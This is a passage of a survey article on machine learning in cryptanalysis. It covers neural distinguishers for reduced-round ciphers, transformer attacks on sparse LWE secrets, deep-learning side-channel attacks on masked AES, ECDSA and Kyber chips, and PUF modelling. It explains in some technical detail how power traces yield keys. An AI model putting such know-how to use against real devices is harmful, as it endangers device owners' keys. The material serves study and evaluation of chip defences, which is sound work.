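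If the learned features are rules about a few bits, a much simpler network should find most of them. In *A Quantization-Aware Training Based Lightweight Method for Neural Distinguishers*, Xiong, Wang and colleagues (2026) restricted the weights of Gohr's network to −1, 0 and 1 and replaced its multiplications with Boolean operations. The simplified network used 13.9% of the original operations, and accuracy on six-round Speck fell by 2.87%. When they simplified only the first layer, four Boolean operations on 16-bit words replaced 128 convolutions, and accuracy fell by 0.3%.

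### Why the successes are on small, weakened ciphers

Gerault, Hambitzer and colleagues, in *Survey* (2025), counted 238 publications that had cited Gohr's paper by February 2025, 71 of which dealt with neural distinguishers. None gives good evidence of a pattern in a full-strength modern cipher. Their earlier edition, *SoK* (2024), collects the best results for each cipher. The table shows how far networks get when given one pair at a time.

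| Cipher | Block size in bits | Rounds detected, of total | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Speck32/64 | 32 | 8 of 22 | 51.4% |
| Speck64/128 | 64 | 8 of 27 | 53.7% |
| Speck128/256 | 128 | 10 of 34 | 59.3% |
| Simon32/64 | 32 | 11 of 32 | 51.8% |
| Simon128/256 | 128 | 20 of 72 | 50.7% |
| Present | 64 | 8 of 31 | 51.2% |
| Katan32 | 32 | 69 of 254 | 50.5% |
| Ascon permutation | 320 | 4 of 12 | 50.7% |

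Neural networks can detect patterns in the output of ciphers reduced to roughly a quarter to a third of their full number of rounds, whatever the block size. They fail beyond that because the bias shrinks quickly with each round. A network learns only from patterns that recur in its training data, and an event with a probability of 2^−40 will almost certainly never appear in ten million (about 2^23) examples.

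A conventional analyst can calculate the probability of a rare event from the cipher's design, without observing it, and describe an attack that waits for it through 2^40 or more encryptions. With a 128-bit block, even an event of probability 2^−100 is far more common than chance, so conventional attacks can reach many rounds at which a network can't distinguish the ciphertext from noise. A 32-bit block has only 2^32 possible plaintexts, so the analyst can't wait for anything much rarer than 2^−31, and the network's disadvantage is small. Researchers can also compute a small cipher's complete difference table and run the attack on an ordinary computer, which lets them establish whether a network has done better.

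Another reason Speck suits the method is that its last round exposes part of the previous state. In a thesis on neural cryptanalysis, Rossi likewise found that Gohr's approach excelled on Speck but was more limited on other designs.

Some papers have claimed much more. One reported an accuracy above 90% on the full 28 rounds of the cipher GIFT-64 and 100% on the full cipher PRIDE, but Gerault and colleagues conclude that its evidence doesn't support such extraordinary claims. Another paper claimed a seven-round distinguisher because its network scored 64.87% on the training data. The network scored 50.02% on fresh data, so it had memorised its examples and learned nothing about the cipher. A third reported 53% on just 1,000 test pairs, where guessing often scores within 1.6 points of 50%.

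Even sound results are hard to compare. Accuracies on eight-round Speck range from 51.4% for networks given one ciphertext pair to 93.9% for a network given 64 ciphertexts at once. Gholizadeh Shahrbejari and Ebrahimi Atani (2026), in *Rich Input Representations in Neural Differential Cryptanalysis*, point out that which network looks better can depend on whether the number of examples or the number of ciphertexts is held fixed. The number of ciphertexts matters more to an attacker, who has to obtain them.

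### What analysts learned from the networks

Someone who designs or defends ciphers could argue that the networks were valuable because they revealed structure that analysts had missed, and that the number of broken rounds is the wrong measure. Speck provides good evidence for this view. Cryptanalysts had studied the cipher for years, but the standard approach used only the difference between the two ciphertexts in a pair. A few minutes of training showed that this discarded useful information, and within four years people had turned the finding into explicit rules that work without a network.

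The claim needs some qualification, though. Bao, Lu and colleagues link their rules to earlier research on how neighbouring bits constrain each other in an addition and on how differential probabilities change when the key is fixed, so analysts already knew some of what they needed but hadn't used it to build a better distinguisher. Gohr also credits manual cryptanalysis with defining the learning task, designing the overall attack and extending the distinguisher to more rounds. Other researchers then needed years of experiments to explain what the network had found.

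Work on neural attacks also exposed a limitation in conventional ones. While studying the paths for their own attacks, Bao, Guo and colleagues noticed that some paths impose extra conditions on the round keys. The best earlier conventional attacks on Speck32/64 used paths with the same kind of condition, so those attacks, too, work for at most half of all keys.

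## Training transformers to recover secrets in lattice cryptography

Gohr's networks failed once enough rounds of a cipher had erased the bias they relied on, but learning with errors (LWE) has no rounds. The attacker sees a long list of linear equations in the secret, each slightly wrong, and machine learning is good at finding rules behind noisy examples. Wenger, Chen and colleagues (2022) therefore trained transformers on LWE samples in *SALSA*. If the equations used ordinary arithmetic, the attacker could solve them by linear regression. The modulus q makes this hard, because each equation reveals only a remainder, which jumps back to 0 whenever the true value reaches a multiple of q.

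### Reading a secret out of a network

The attack trains a network for one secret. Each training example is a sample (a, b), and the network has to predict b from the n coefficients in a. Wenger and colleagues wrote the integers in base 81, so that each sample became a sequence of symbols, like a sentence in a translation system. The data do not include the secret s itself. But predicting b better than chance requires some information about s, so a network that does this must have stored such information in its weights.

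An attacker can extract the secret from the trained network in two main ways. The direct method gives the network an artificial input whose coefficients are all 0 except the i-th, which is a large number K. The correct output is K·s_i, so if the secret consists of zeros and ones, an output near 0 suggests that s_i is 0 and an output near K suggests that it is 1. The other method changes the i-th coefficient of an ordinary input by a random amount. If s_i is 0, that coefficient has no effect on b, so the network's prediction should hardly change.

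The attacker can check any guess s′ by computing b − a·s′ for many samples. A correct guess leaves only the errors, which had a standard deviation of 3 in the main experiments, where q was 251. A wrong guess leaves nearly uniform remainders, with a standard deviation of about 72.5. Because this check takes little computation, the network doesn't have to predict b accurately. The attack often recovered the secret within one or two rounds of training after the network's predictions started to improve.

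The secrets in these experiments were very sparse, meaning that they had few nonzero entries, a number called the weight. In dimension 128, Wenger and colleagues recovered secrets of weight 3, using about 5 million samples and 46 hours on two graphics cards. There are only 341,376 ways to place three ones among 128 positions, so an ordinary computer could have tried them all. In dimension 50, increasing the weight from 3 to 4 raised the time from 4.7 hours to 49.9 hours.

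### Shrinking the coefficients first

The limit of three or four ones arises because, with more ones, a·s often wraps around the modulus, which makes the pattern much harder to learn. For a binary secret of weight h, a·s is a sum of h coefficients. If the coefficients are uniform over a range of width q centred on 0, each has a standard deviation of q/√12, and the sum has a standard deviation of q√(h/12). At h = 3 this equals q/2, so about 68% of the sums stay between −q/2 and q/2 and do not wrap. For those samples, b is a linear function of a plus noise. When Wenger and colleagues artificially restricted the size of the coefficients in dimension 50, they could recover secrets with 15 ones instead of 4.

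A real attacker can't choose the coefficients, but can combine samples to get smaller ones. In the first section's example, with q = 17 and secret (4, 7), the second sample has coefficients (3, 11) and b = 3. Since 11 and −6 are the same modulo 17, the value of a·s is 3 × 4 − 6 × 7 = −30, which wraps around twice to give 4. Subtracting the fourth sample, (1, 13) with b = 11, leaves coefficients (2, −2) and b = −8. Now a·s is 8 − 14 = −6, with no wrapping, but the error has grown from −1 to −2 because subtracting the samples also combined their errors.

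Lattice reduction is a family of algorithms that find such combinations in hundreds of dimensions. If the rows of a matrix A are the coefficients of many samples, the algorithm looks for a matrix R of whole numbers such that RA has small entries. The new samples satisfy

Rb = (RA)·s + Re (mod q),

so they have the same secret, smaller coefficients and larger errors. Li, Malhou and colleagues (2023), in *SALSA PICANTE*, added this step before training. They also reduced the number of intercepted samples from millions to 4n. From those 4n, they repeatedly picked n at random and reduced the resulting matrix, until they had about 4 million training examples. This worked about as well as starting from millions of independent samples.

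In dimension 256 with a 23-bit modulus, PICANTE recovered a secret of weight 31, one of about 2^133 possibilities. This took about 62 hours, assuming each of 8,300 matrices had its own processor. The standard classical method, the primal attack, builds a lattice whose shortest vector reveals the secret, then uses lattice reduction to find that vector. On problems of the same size, its successful runs took between 231 and 336 processor-hours.

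PICANTE finished sooner than the classical attack, but at 52 processor-hours per matrix, its preprocessing took about 430,000 processor-hours, more than a thousand times the work of a successful classical run. Li and colleagues acknowledged that their attack needs many more processors, but they expected its advantage to grow in higher dimensions, where the classical attack requires forms of lattice reduction that take more and more computation.

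### Larger dimensions and other secrets

In *SALSA VERDE*, Li, Wenger and colleagues (2023) made the preprocessing up to 45 times faster and extended the attack to ternary secrets, whose entries are −1, 0 or 1. The attacker first finds the nonzero positions as before. To compare two of these positions, the attacker adds a number c to one coefficient and subtracts c from the other. If the two secret entries are equal, b stays the same. These comparisons sort the nonzero entries into two groups, and the attacker then only has to test which group is 1 and which is −1. For secrets drawn from a narrow bell curve, the researchers found the nonzero positions but didn't recover their values.

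*SALSA FRESCA* (Stevens, Wenger and colleagues, 2024) then used a newer reduction algorithm that cut preprocessing time by another factor of 25. It also changed the network's representation of each integer to a point on a circle, which places q − 1 next to 0, as modular arithmetic requires. With these changes and only a million training examples, the attack reached dimension 1024.

The table gives some of the main results. The times for the last three attacks assume one processor per matrix, or about 1,000 to 8,000 processors.

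| Attack | Dimension n | Modulus | Highest weight recovered | Intercepted samples | Elapsed time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SALSA | 128 | 8 bits | 3, binary | about 5 million | 46 hours |
| PICANTE | 256 | 23 bits | 31, binary | 1,024 | 62 hours |
| PICANTE | 350 | 32 bits | 60, binary | 1,400 | about 250 hours |
| VERDE | 256 | 12 bits | 9, ternary | 1,024 | 4.5 hours |
| VERDE | 512 | 41 bits | 63, binary | 2,048 | 858 hours |
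| FRESCA | 512 | 41 bits | 44, binary | 2,048 | 50 hours |
| FRESCA | 768 | 35 bits | 9, binary | 3,072 | 27 hours |
| FRESCA | 1024 | 50 bits | 13, binary | 4,096 | 73 hours |

These are the best cases, and many attempts failed. For instance, PICANTE recovered only one of five secrets of weight 60. FRESCA's figure of 44 in dimension 512 comes from an experiment that tested only weights from 30 to 45. In a separate experiment on secrets of higher weight, the same kind of network reached 66.

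The modulus matters as much as the dimension, and a smaller one makes the problem harder. In dimension 256, VERDE's preprocessing shrank the spread of the coefficients to 0.43 of its original value with a 20-bit modulus, but only to 0.77 with a 12-bit modulus. The highest weight recovered in ten attempts fell from 33 to 6. Li and colleagues derived a rough rule for this. If preprocessing multiplies the spread by ρ, then a·s usually avoids wrapping as long as

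h ≤ 3/ρ².

For ρ = 0.43 the rule gives 16, and for ρ = 0.77 it gives 5. It gets the trend right but underestimates the best results by about a factor of two, because preprocessing makes some secrets easier to recover than others of the same weight. In 210 experiments, recovery occurred when at least about 67% of the samples needed no wrapping.

Li and colleagues concluded that the transformers were not good at modular arithmetic. The networks mostly solved an easier problem, ordinary linear regression with noise, and lattice reduction determined which secrets were easy enough to recover. Making the network bigger barely helped. When Stevens and colleagues tested two networks on 100 secrets, one with 1.3 million weights recovered 23% and one with 27 million recovered 24%.

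### The same attack without a network

If most of the work happens before training, a simpler method might be able to recover the secret. Nolte, Malhou and colleagues (2024), many of whom had worked on SALSA, found one in *The Cool and the Cruel* by examining the reduced samples. The coefficients in the first columns were still uniform over the whole range, while all the others had become small. They called the secret's entries for those first columns "cruel" and the rest "cool". Roughly ρ²n entries are cruel, which came to 75 out of 512 for a 41-bit modulus.

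The attacker guesses the cruel entries, sets all the cool ones to 0, and computes b − a·s′ on the reduced samples. A correct guess leaves only the errors and the small contributions from the cool entries, so the results cluster slightly around 0. If even one cruel entry is wrong, they look almost uniform. The attacker tries guesses in order of increasing weight until the spread drops, then recovers the cool entries one at a time, since setting an entry to its correct value reduces the spread further.

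This result is directly comparable with FRESCA's, because both teams attacked dimension 512 with a 41-bit modulus and their preprocessing was equally effective. FRESCA then took 36.9 hours of training on one graphics card to recover a secret of weight 44. Nolte and colleagues recovered secrets of weight 60 in about six minutes on the same type of card. Those secrets had seven 1s among the cruel entries, and 54% of secrets of that weight have seven or fewer. Each additional 1 among the cruel entries multiplies the number of guesses, and the search took 26 minutes with eight.

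Many practical schemes use ring-LWE, a version in which the rows of A are rotated copies of one another, with some signs changed. This makes the schemes faster but also helps the attacker, who can move the cruel region to a different part of the secret without repeating the lattice reduction. The attacker then needs to find only one position where the region contains few ones.

### The benchmark and its critics

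Wenger, Saxena and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Attacks on Learning with Errors*, compared four attacks using the dimension and modulus of real schemes but artificially sparse secrets. One target was Kyber, which NIST standardised as ML-KEM. With the parameters of its smallest version, SALSA and the cool-and-cruel attack recovered secrets of weight 9 to 11 in 28 to 36 hours, while the primal attack recovered nothing in more than 1,100 hours. The fourth method, a dual attack, could only tell LWE samples from random ones, and only for secrets of weight up to 4. The team also recovered secrets of much higher weight when a poor random number generator produced the public coefficients.

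Lattice cryptographers disputed both the comparison and the novelty of the attacks. *Cool + Cruel = Dual, and New Benchmarks for Sparse LWE* (Karenin, Kirshanova and colleagues, Eurocrypt 2026) showed that the cool-and-cruel attack is a version of a dual attack that Martin Albrecht published in 2017.

A dual attack looks for a list of whole numbers w such that wA has small entries modulo q, then computes w·b, which equals (wA)·s + w·e. This value tends to be near 0 if b comes from LWE with a small secret, and is uniform if b is random. The attacker can guess part of the secret, subtract its contribution, and use this difference to check the guess. Each row of the matrix R in the SALSA papers is such a w, so the preprocessing already performs the main computation of a dual attack. Nolte and colleagues noted that their method resembled earlier hybrid attacks, which combine guessing with lattice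 reduction, but they said the split into cruel and cool entries was distinct from the "Z-shape", a well-known pattern in the vector lengths of a reduced lattice. Karenin and colleagues proved that the split follows from that pattern.

Karenin and colleagues are more cautious about SALSA itself. Its networks train on the same reduced vectors, and its method of changing one coefficient at a time resembles Oded Regev's proof that anyone who can recognise LWE samples can also find the secret. They conclude that the trained model "appears to implicitly realise" the test at the centre of a dual attack.

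Their experiments also reversed the benchmark's ranking. Since most entries of a sparse secret are 0, an attacker can guess that some entries are 0, drop them, and run the primal attack on a smaller lattice. With 11 nonzero entries among 512, a random choice of 100 entries contains only zeros about 9% of the time, so a few dozen attempts will probably include one that does. In dimension 128 with a 50-bit modulus, this method succeeded in all ten trials, compared with eight for the cool-and-cruel attack on the same machine, and took a similar time.

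A related version of the primal attack solved the benchmark's first problem with Kyber-style secrets in five of six trials, within six hours, on a server with 96 processor cores and one graphics card. The cool-and-cruel attack had succeeded in two of ten trials and needed at least 28 hours with 161 cores and 256 older graphics cards. The primal attack also recovered a secret of weight 12 in 36.4 hours. Kirshanova adds in a talk on the project, *Cool + Cruel = Dual*, that the primal attack needs fewer LWE samples.

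These results strongly support the view that the gains came from lattice reduction, as do the experiments with larger networks and the success of the attack without a network. However, Wenger and colleagues had wanted their benchmark to encourage others to implement and improve the existing attacks, and Karenin and colleagues did so.

### How sparse a secret has to be

ML-KEM's secrets are small but not sparse. Its smallest version has 512 secret entries and the 12-bit modulus 3329. Each entry is the number of heads in three coin tosses minus the number in another three, so it lies between −3 and 3. An entry is 0 with probability 20/64, so about 352 of the 512 entries are nonzero, compared with 9 to 12 in the attacks above. The chance that a properly generated key has 11 or fewer nonzero entries is about 2^−773. The larger versions average about 480 nonzero entries out of 768 and 640 out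 of 1,024.

An attacker on the smallest version would also have only 768 samples for each secret, according to Wenger and colleagues in *SALSA*. PICANTE's rule of 4n samples would require 2,048.

Sparse secrets occur in homomorphic encryption, which lets a server compute on data without decrypting it. Keeping most entries at 0 speeds up these computations and helps with the long calculations needed to run a neural network on encrypted data. One scheme, HEAAN, uses 64 nonzero entries out of 32,768. Karenin and colleagues cite proposals with as few as 22 and 24 nonzero entries in large dimensions.

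The published attacks haven't reached recommended settings. In dimension 1024, current guidance for ternary secrets allows a modulus of at most 26 bits. FRESCA recovered a secret of weight 13 with a 50-bit modulus, and the larger modulus makes the problem much easier. PICANTE notes that designers could block its attack by using general binary secrets, in which about half the entries are 1.

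## Recovering keys from physical devices

ML-KEM's secrets have too many nonzero entries for the published attacks on sparse LWE, but a chip that uses ML-KEM still has to load its secret and compute with it. A chip can leak the key of even a mathematically sound cipher, because its power use at any moment depends on the data it is handling. Transistors draw current when they switch between 0 and 1. On simple microcontrollers, for example, storing a byte takes slightly more or less power depending on how many of its eight bits are 1. The changing currents also produce a faint radio signal, which a small coil of wire near the chip can pick up.

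AES shows why a small leak can be enough. In the first round, the chip combines each byte p of the plaintext with a byte k of the key and looks up the result in a fixed table S:

z = S(p ⊕ k).

An attacker who knows p and learns z can read the table backwards to get k. Even partial information about z helps, because there are only 256 possible values of k to compare. Attacking the 16 bytes of an AES-128 key one at a time means comparing 16 × 256 = 4,096 candidates instead of 2^128.

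### A profiled attack step by step

In a profiled attack, the attacker first practises on a copy of the target chip. *Deep Learning for Embedded Security Evaluation* (Prouff, 2018) calls them the clone device and the target device. The attacker runs the cipher many times on the clone with known keys and plaintexts, and records the power use or radio emission of each run. Each recording, called a trace, is a sequence of hundreds to millions of measurements.

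Since the attacker knows p and k for every run on the clone, they can label each trace with the correct z and train a network to predict z from the trace. The network outputs a probability for each of the 256 possible values. The attacker could also train it to predict k directly, but Benadjila, Prouff and colleagues (2019) point out in *Deep learning for side-channel analysis and introduction to ASCAD database* that the network would then also have to learn the table S, which the attacker already knows.

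The attacker then records traces x_1, …, x_N on the target, where the plaintexts p_1, …, p_N are known and the key is fixed but unknown. Each candidate k implies a value of z for each trace, and its score is

d_k = Σ log F(x_i)[S(p_i ⊕ k)],

where F(x_i)[z] is the probability that the network assigns to z after reading trace x_i. The candidate with the highest score is the best guess. As with Gohr's distinguisher, many weak predictions can add up to a reliable one.

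For example, suppose the key has two bits, so that k, p and z all lie between 0 and 3, and S maps 0, 1, 2, 3 to 2, 0, 3, 1. The attacker records three traces with the plaintexts 0, 1 and 3. For the first trace, the network gives the values z = 0, 1, 2, 3 the probabilities 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.3. Key 0 would have produced z = S(0) = 2, so it gets 0.4, and key 2 would have produced z = S(2) = 3, so it gets 0.3. The table shows these probabilities and those for the other two traces.

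| Candidate key | Trace 1 | Trace 2 | Trace 3 | Product | Score (log2) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.008 | −6.97 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.002 | −8.97 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.048 | −4.38 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.018 | −5.80 |

Key 0 looks most likely after the first trace, but key 2 is clearly ahead after three. Researchers usually report the true key's average rank, or the number of traces an attacker needs to rank it first.

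In the template attack, the older version of this method, the attacker assumes that the traces for each value of z follow a multidimensional bell curve and estimates its centre and spread instead of training a network. With 700 measurements per trace, describing the spread alone takes 245,350 numbers for each value of z. Attackers therefore had to choose a few informative moments beforehand. They also had to line up the traces so that the same moment always fell in the same place.

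### Random delays

Designers can make the traces harder to align by having the chip run a random number of useless instructions or by making its clock unstable. A convolutional network suits this problem because it slides the same small filters along the whole trace, so it can recognise a pattern wherever it occurs.

Cagli, Dumas and Prouff (2017), in *Convolutional Neural Networks with Data Augmentation against Jitter-Based Countermeasures*, tested this on a small microcontroller that ran between 0 and 127 dummy instructions before an AES table lookup. They trained a network with about 870,000 weights to predict how many bits of z were 1, and deliberately gave it only 1,000 traces, fewer than the 1,152 combinations of bit count and delay. The network memorised all 1,000 traces but was right on only 27% of new ones. It almost always predicted four, which is correct for 27% of all bytes. The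 attack failed even with 1,000 traces from the target.

They fixed this by shifting each training trace by a random amount of up to 500 measurements, so that the network could no longer rely on position. Accuracy on new traces rose to 78%, and seven traces were enough to recover the key byte. With shifts of at most 100 measurements, accuracy was 32% and the attack needed 101 traces. A convolutional design is therefore not enough to handle delays without suitable training data.

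Cagli and colleagues thought dummy instructions were not a serious obstacle even for attackers without neural networks. They expected networks to help more against unstable clocks, which stretch and squeeze a trace so that no single shift can align it. For that case they also inserted and deleted measurements at random during training.

### Masking

Masking is meant to remove the link between any single measurement and the secret. For each encryption, the chip draws a fresh random value m and splits z into two shares, z ⊕ m and m, which it processes at different times. Each share alone is random regardless of z, as in a one-time pad. First-order masking uses two shares, second-order masking uses three, and so on.

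The attacker has to combine measurements of all the shares. Suppose z is a single bit split into two shares, and the chip handles them at different moments. Its power use at each moment is −1 if the share is 0 and +1 if the share is 1, plus noise. Each measurement alone averages 0 for either value of z. But the shares agree if z is 0 and differ if z is 1, so the product of the two measurements averages +1 in the first case and −1 in the second. Multiplying the measurements also multiplies their noise, so each extra share makes the attack harder.

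In a classical attack, an analyst has to find the right moments in the traces and choose how to combine them. A network with nonlinear layers can learn to do both from labelled traces, even if the masks are unknown. Benadjila and colleagues credit Maghrebi, Portigliatti and Prouff with showing in 2016 that deep learning could defeat masking, but say that early papers gave too little detail about their networks for others to reproduce the results.

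ASCAD is a public collection of 60,000 radio-emission traces from an 8-bit chip running AES with first-order masking. Each trace has 100,000 measurements, of which ASCAD's creators kept 700 for their own experiments. On well-aligned traces, their best convolutional network performed about as well as a template attack that first compressed each trace to ten numbers. Template attacks can handle masking because they record how pairs of measurements vary together. When the researchers shifted the traces randomly by up to 100 measurements, the template attack failed, and the convolutional network did best of all the methods they tried.

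The choice of 700 measurements also made the task easier. The researchers used the known masks to find where the chip leaked, which an attacker with a finished product usually can't do. Gammell and Roy (2026) skipped this step in *A Simple Transformer Pipeline for Full-Key Side-Channel Attacks on Uncropped Datasets*, giving whole ASCAD traces to a standard transformer that predicted values for all 16 key bytes at once. On the variable-key version of ASCAD, the network identified the value for the third byte, the usual test case, from a single trace with 99.97% accuracy. Training took 2.8 hours on one graphics card. On the fixed-key version, an earlier method needed 2 to 20 traces, depending on the byte, while theirs needed an average of at most 1.06 for each of the same bytes.

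If each of the 16 bytes were predicted with 99.97% accuracy, a single trace would reveal the whole key at least 99.5% of the time, since the chance of an error in any of the bytes would be at most 0.48%. Gammell and Roy caution that they may have spent more effort on tuning than earlier teams, so their results don't show that their design is better. They also tested only AES with first-order masking.

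### One model for several algorithms

Public-key signatures are a harder target because the chip uses a new secret each time. To sign a message with hash h, the elliptic-curve scheme ECDSA picks a random number t, multiplies a fixed curve point by t to get a number r, and computes

s = t^−1 (h + r·d) mod n,

where d is the private key and n is a public constant. The signature is (r, s). Anyone who learns t for one signature can calculate d = r^−1 (s·t − h) mod n. But the attacker gets only one trace for each t, so they can't add up scores over many traces as they can with AES.

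In *Generalized Power Attacks against Crypto Hardware using Long-Range Deep Learning*, Bursztein, Invernizzi and colleagues (2023) attacked four ECDSA implementations with one transformer-based model, GPAM, which reads raw traces of up to 17 million measurements. The first implementation had no masking. The second split the secret value t into a random number and the difference between t and that number. The third divided t by a random number and used the quotient and remainder, and the fourth combined both methods. They trained the model on one chip and tested it on another of the same type.

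| Masking of t | Accuracy on the first 8 bits | Accuracy on the first 4 bits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 100% | not given |
| Random difference | 78.8% | 94.8% |
| Random division | 66.2% | 96.4% |
| Both | 8.6% | 71.9% |
| Guessing | 0.4% | 6.25% |

Four bits of t are not enough to calculate d, but they turn each signature into an equation for d with a limited unknown part. Lattice reduction, the method behind the preprocessing in the LWE attacks, can solve about 80 such equations together, which supply 320 bits of information about a 256-bit key. But almost all 80 predictions have to be right. At 94.8% accuracy, a random choice of 80 signatures is free of errors only 1.4% of the time, and at 71.9% almost never.

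Bursztein and colleagues therefore started from about 7,800 signatures and favoured those the model predicted with high confidence. They recovered the private key from all three masked implementations, and the lattice step took minutes. For the implementation with both kinds of masking, they also had to discard predictions with suspiciously high confidence. They found that rule by trial and error and don't claim it would work on other data.

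The model had a large advantage in training because it learned to predict the random masks as well as t. In one set of tests on the random-difference version, it predicted the first byte with 81.5% accuracy when trained with the masks, but did no better than chance without them. It learned the masked values first and the secret only afterwards. A chip's own designers can record the masks, but an outside attacker often can't. Against random division, the model trained without the masks still predicted the first four bits with 85.8% accuracy, which was enough to recover the private key.

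In a public contest on masked AES hardware, GPAM detected leakage but didn't recover the full key from 290,000 traces of one chip or 901,000 of another. About 2^70 to 2^90 candidate keys remained. Bursztein and colleagues present the model as a way for engineers without specialist training to find leaks, and expect custom attacks to remain stronger against particular targets.

### Attacks on masked Kyber

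Kyber, which became ML-KEM, sets up a shared key by encrypting a random 256-bit message. The receiving chip decrypts the message, then encrypts it again to check that nobody tampered with the ciphertext. During this second encryption, the chip turns each bit of the message into either 0 or 1665, two values that can look very different in a power trace. An attacker who reads all 256 bits can calculate the shared key for that session.

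Dubrova, Ngo and Gärtner (2022), in *Breaking a Fifth-Order Masked Implementation of CRYSTALS-Kyber by Copy-Paste*, attacked Kyber on a common ARM processor with up to fifth-order masking, which at the fifth order splits each value into six shares. Training a network from scratch on six shares is difficult because any smaller set of them reveals nothing about the value. The researchers instead trained a network on fewer shares, copied part of it into a larger network and trained that on the next level of masking. The resulting networks recovered individual message bits with more than 99% probability.

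At 99% accuracy per bit, one trace recovers the whole message only about 8% of the time if the errors are independent. An attacker who can send the chip the same ciphertext again gets another trace with fresh masks. A majority vote over three traces would raise the chance of full recovery to about 93%.

Reading messages can also expose the long-term secret key. The attacker sends crafted ciphertexts whose decrypted messages depend on a few entries of the secret, then reads those messages from the traces. In *A Side-Channel Attack on a Bitsliced Higher-Order Masked CRYSTALS-Kyber Implementation*, Wang, Brisfors and Dubrova recovered both shared and secret keys from a masked version of Kyber that handles many bits in parallel, which usually makes side-channel attacks harder. The leak was in a step that converts shares combined by XOR into shares combined by addition.

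An attacker doesn't always need a neural network. Ledger Donjon's *A Second-Order Side-Channel Attack on Masked Kyber768* describes breaking first-order masking on an ARM chip by combining measurements of the two shares with a classical statistical test. None of these attacks makes the LWE problem easier to solve, and another implementation of the same standard may not leak in the same place.

### Whether the results carry over to other devices

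These attacks may matter less in practice because the attacker needs a similar device, physical access to the target and, in some cases, knowledge of the masks. For a mass-market product, buying a copy is easy, but loading chosen keys into it may not be. Some attacks don't need a copy. In an earlier part of its series, Ledger Donjon used a deep-learning attack without profiling to break an unmasked version of ML-KEM. In attacks of this kind, the analyst uses only traces from the target and trains a separate network for each candidate key, using labels that the candidate implies, such as one bit of an intermediate value. Labels from a wrong candidate have little connection to the traces, so the right candidate is the one whose network learns best.

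Another problem is that two chips from the same production line produce slightly different traces. A network may learn features of the clone that the target doesn't share, and an experiment that takes its training and test traces from a single chip, as in ASCAD, can't detect this. The ECDSA results are stronger evidence because they come from a second chip, but both chips were of the same type and were measured with the same kind of equipment. The results don't guarantee success against a phone or bank card with other components nearby.

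Results can also depend heavily on the dataset. Zhou and Standaert, whose network outperformed earlier ones on ASCAD, warn that their conclusions are specific to the implementation and could change with other data or settings. Even within one implementation, GPAM predicted the first byte of t correctly 66% of the time but did no better than guessing on a middle byte. A single-trace attack on ASCAD is therefore good evidence that first-order masking doesn't adequately protect a simple, quiet chip, but it doesn't show how many traces an attacker would need against a modern secure chip.

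### How designers respond

Even a bug-free cryptographic program can leak, so designers need separate protections. They can add shares, noise and random delays, or shuffle independent operations on each run. These measures use time, power and random numbers, and their implementations can leak too. A newer public dataset, ASCADv2, contains traces of AES protected by shuffling and a stronger form of masking that multiplies by random values as well as adding them. Bursztein and colleagues predicted the multiplying mask with 100% accuracy and positions in the shuffled order with 95% accuracy. Their model predicted the masked AES values with only 1.2% accuracy, compared with 0.4% for guessing, but about 80 traces were enough to rank the true key bytes first. A specialised attack on the same data needed about 60.

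Stacking several protections therefore doesn't guarantee security. Maghrebi (2019) also found, using simulated and real traces, that deep-learning attacks remained very efficient against combinations of countermeasures. Designers can also change keys often, so that an attacker never collects many traces for the same key, but this doesn't help if one trace is enough to recover the key.

Chip makers can use the same networks to test a design before they sell it. Because they know the masks, their tests are stricter than most real attacks. Bursztein and colleagues estimate that adapting their model to a new target costs less than $2,500 in rented computing. A failed attack is still weak evidence that a design is safe, since in their experiments the attack on the most heavily masked ECDSA version began to work only after about 110,000 training traces.

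### Chips that answer challenges

Another approach is to store no key. A physical unclonable function (PUF) is a circuit whose behaviour depends on tiny manufacturing differences that nobody can reproduce. The maker records its responses to some random challenges before shipping the chip, and can later recognise the chip by sending one of those challenges again and comparing the responses. The scheme is secure only if someone who sees many responses can't predict the next one.

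In an arbiter PUF, two electrical signals race through a series of stages. Each bit of the challenge decides whether the signals go straight through a stage or swap paths, and the response is 1 or 0 depending on which signal finishes first. With 64 stages there are 2^64 possible challenges, far too many to record. But the circuit is much simpler than that number suggests. If D_i is the lead of one signal after stage i, and c_i is the challenge bit, then

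D_i = (1 − 2c_i)·D_{i−1} + δ_i(c_i),

where δ_i(c_i) is the difference in delay that the stage adds. Swapping paths only reverses the sign of the existing lead. When an attacker works through all the stages, the final lead becomes a weighted sum of 65 numbers, 64 of which are products of the terms (1 − 2c_i), and one of which is constant. The weights are fixed for each chip, so a network with a single neuron can represent the whole PUF.

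In 2010, Ulrich Rührmair and colleagues learned those weights using logistic regression, which is equivalent to training such a one-neuron network. With 2,555 responses and a fraction of a second of training, they could predict the output of a simulated 64-stage PUF with 99% accuracy. Designers had already proposed running several chains on the same challenge and releasing only the XOR of their outputs, so that the response is no longer the sign of one weighted sum. Against this design, the attack needed about 12,000 responses to reach 99% accuracy with four chains, 80,000 with five and 200,000 with six. Nils Wisiol and colleagues later used networks with several layers and millions of responses to imitate designs with more chains.

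Designers can't keep adding chains, because the circuits are noisy. If noise flips each chain's output 2% of the time, the XOR of ten chains is wrong about 17% of the time, and the maker has trouble recognising its own chip. A more practical defence is to limit how many responses anyone can collect, but the PUF's security then depends on the circuitry that enforces the limit.

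## Neural networks used as ciphers and for key exchange

The weights of an arbiter PUF are fixed, so an attacker who collects enough responses can learn them. In *Secure exchange of information by synchronization of neural networks*, Kanter, Kinzel and Kanter (2001) proposed using weights that keep changing as the secret. Two people who have never met each run a small neural network. The networks train on each other's outputs over a public channel until their weights match, and the two people then turn those weights into a key.

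Conventional key exchange relies on number theory and needs arithmetic with very large numbers. This scheme only adds and subtracts small integers, an advantage that *Dynamics of neural cryptography* emphasises. Andreas Ruttor's doctoral thesis, *Neural Synchronization and Cryptography* (2007), cites versions for embedded chips and ad hoc wireless networks.

### The tree parity machine

Both people use a network called a tree parity machine. It has K hidden units, each with its own N inputs and N weights. The inputs are +1 or −1, and the weights are whole numbers from −L to L. Hidden unit k computes the sign of its weighted sum, and the machine's output τ is the product of the signs:

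σ_k = sign(w_k1·x_k1 + … + w_kN·x_kN),  τ = σ_1·σ_2·…·σ_K.

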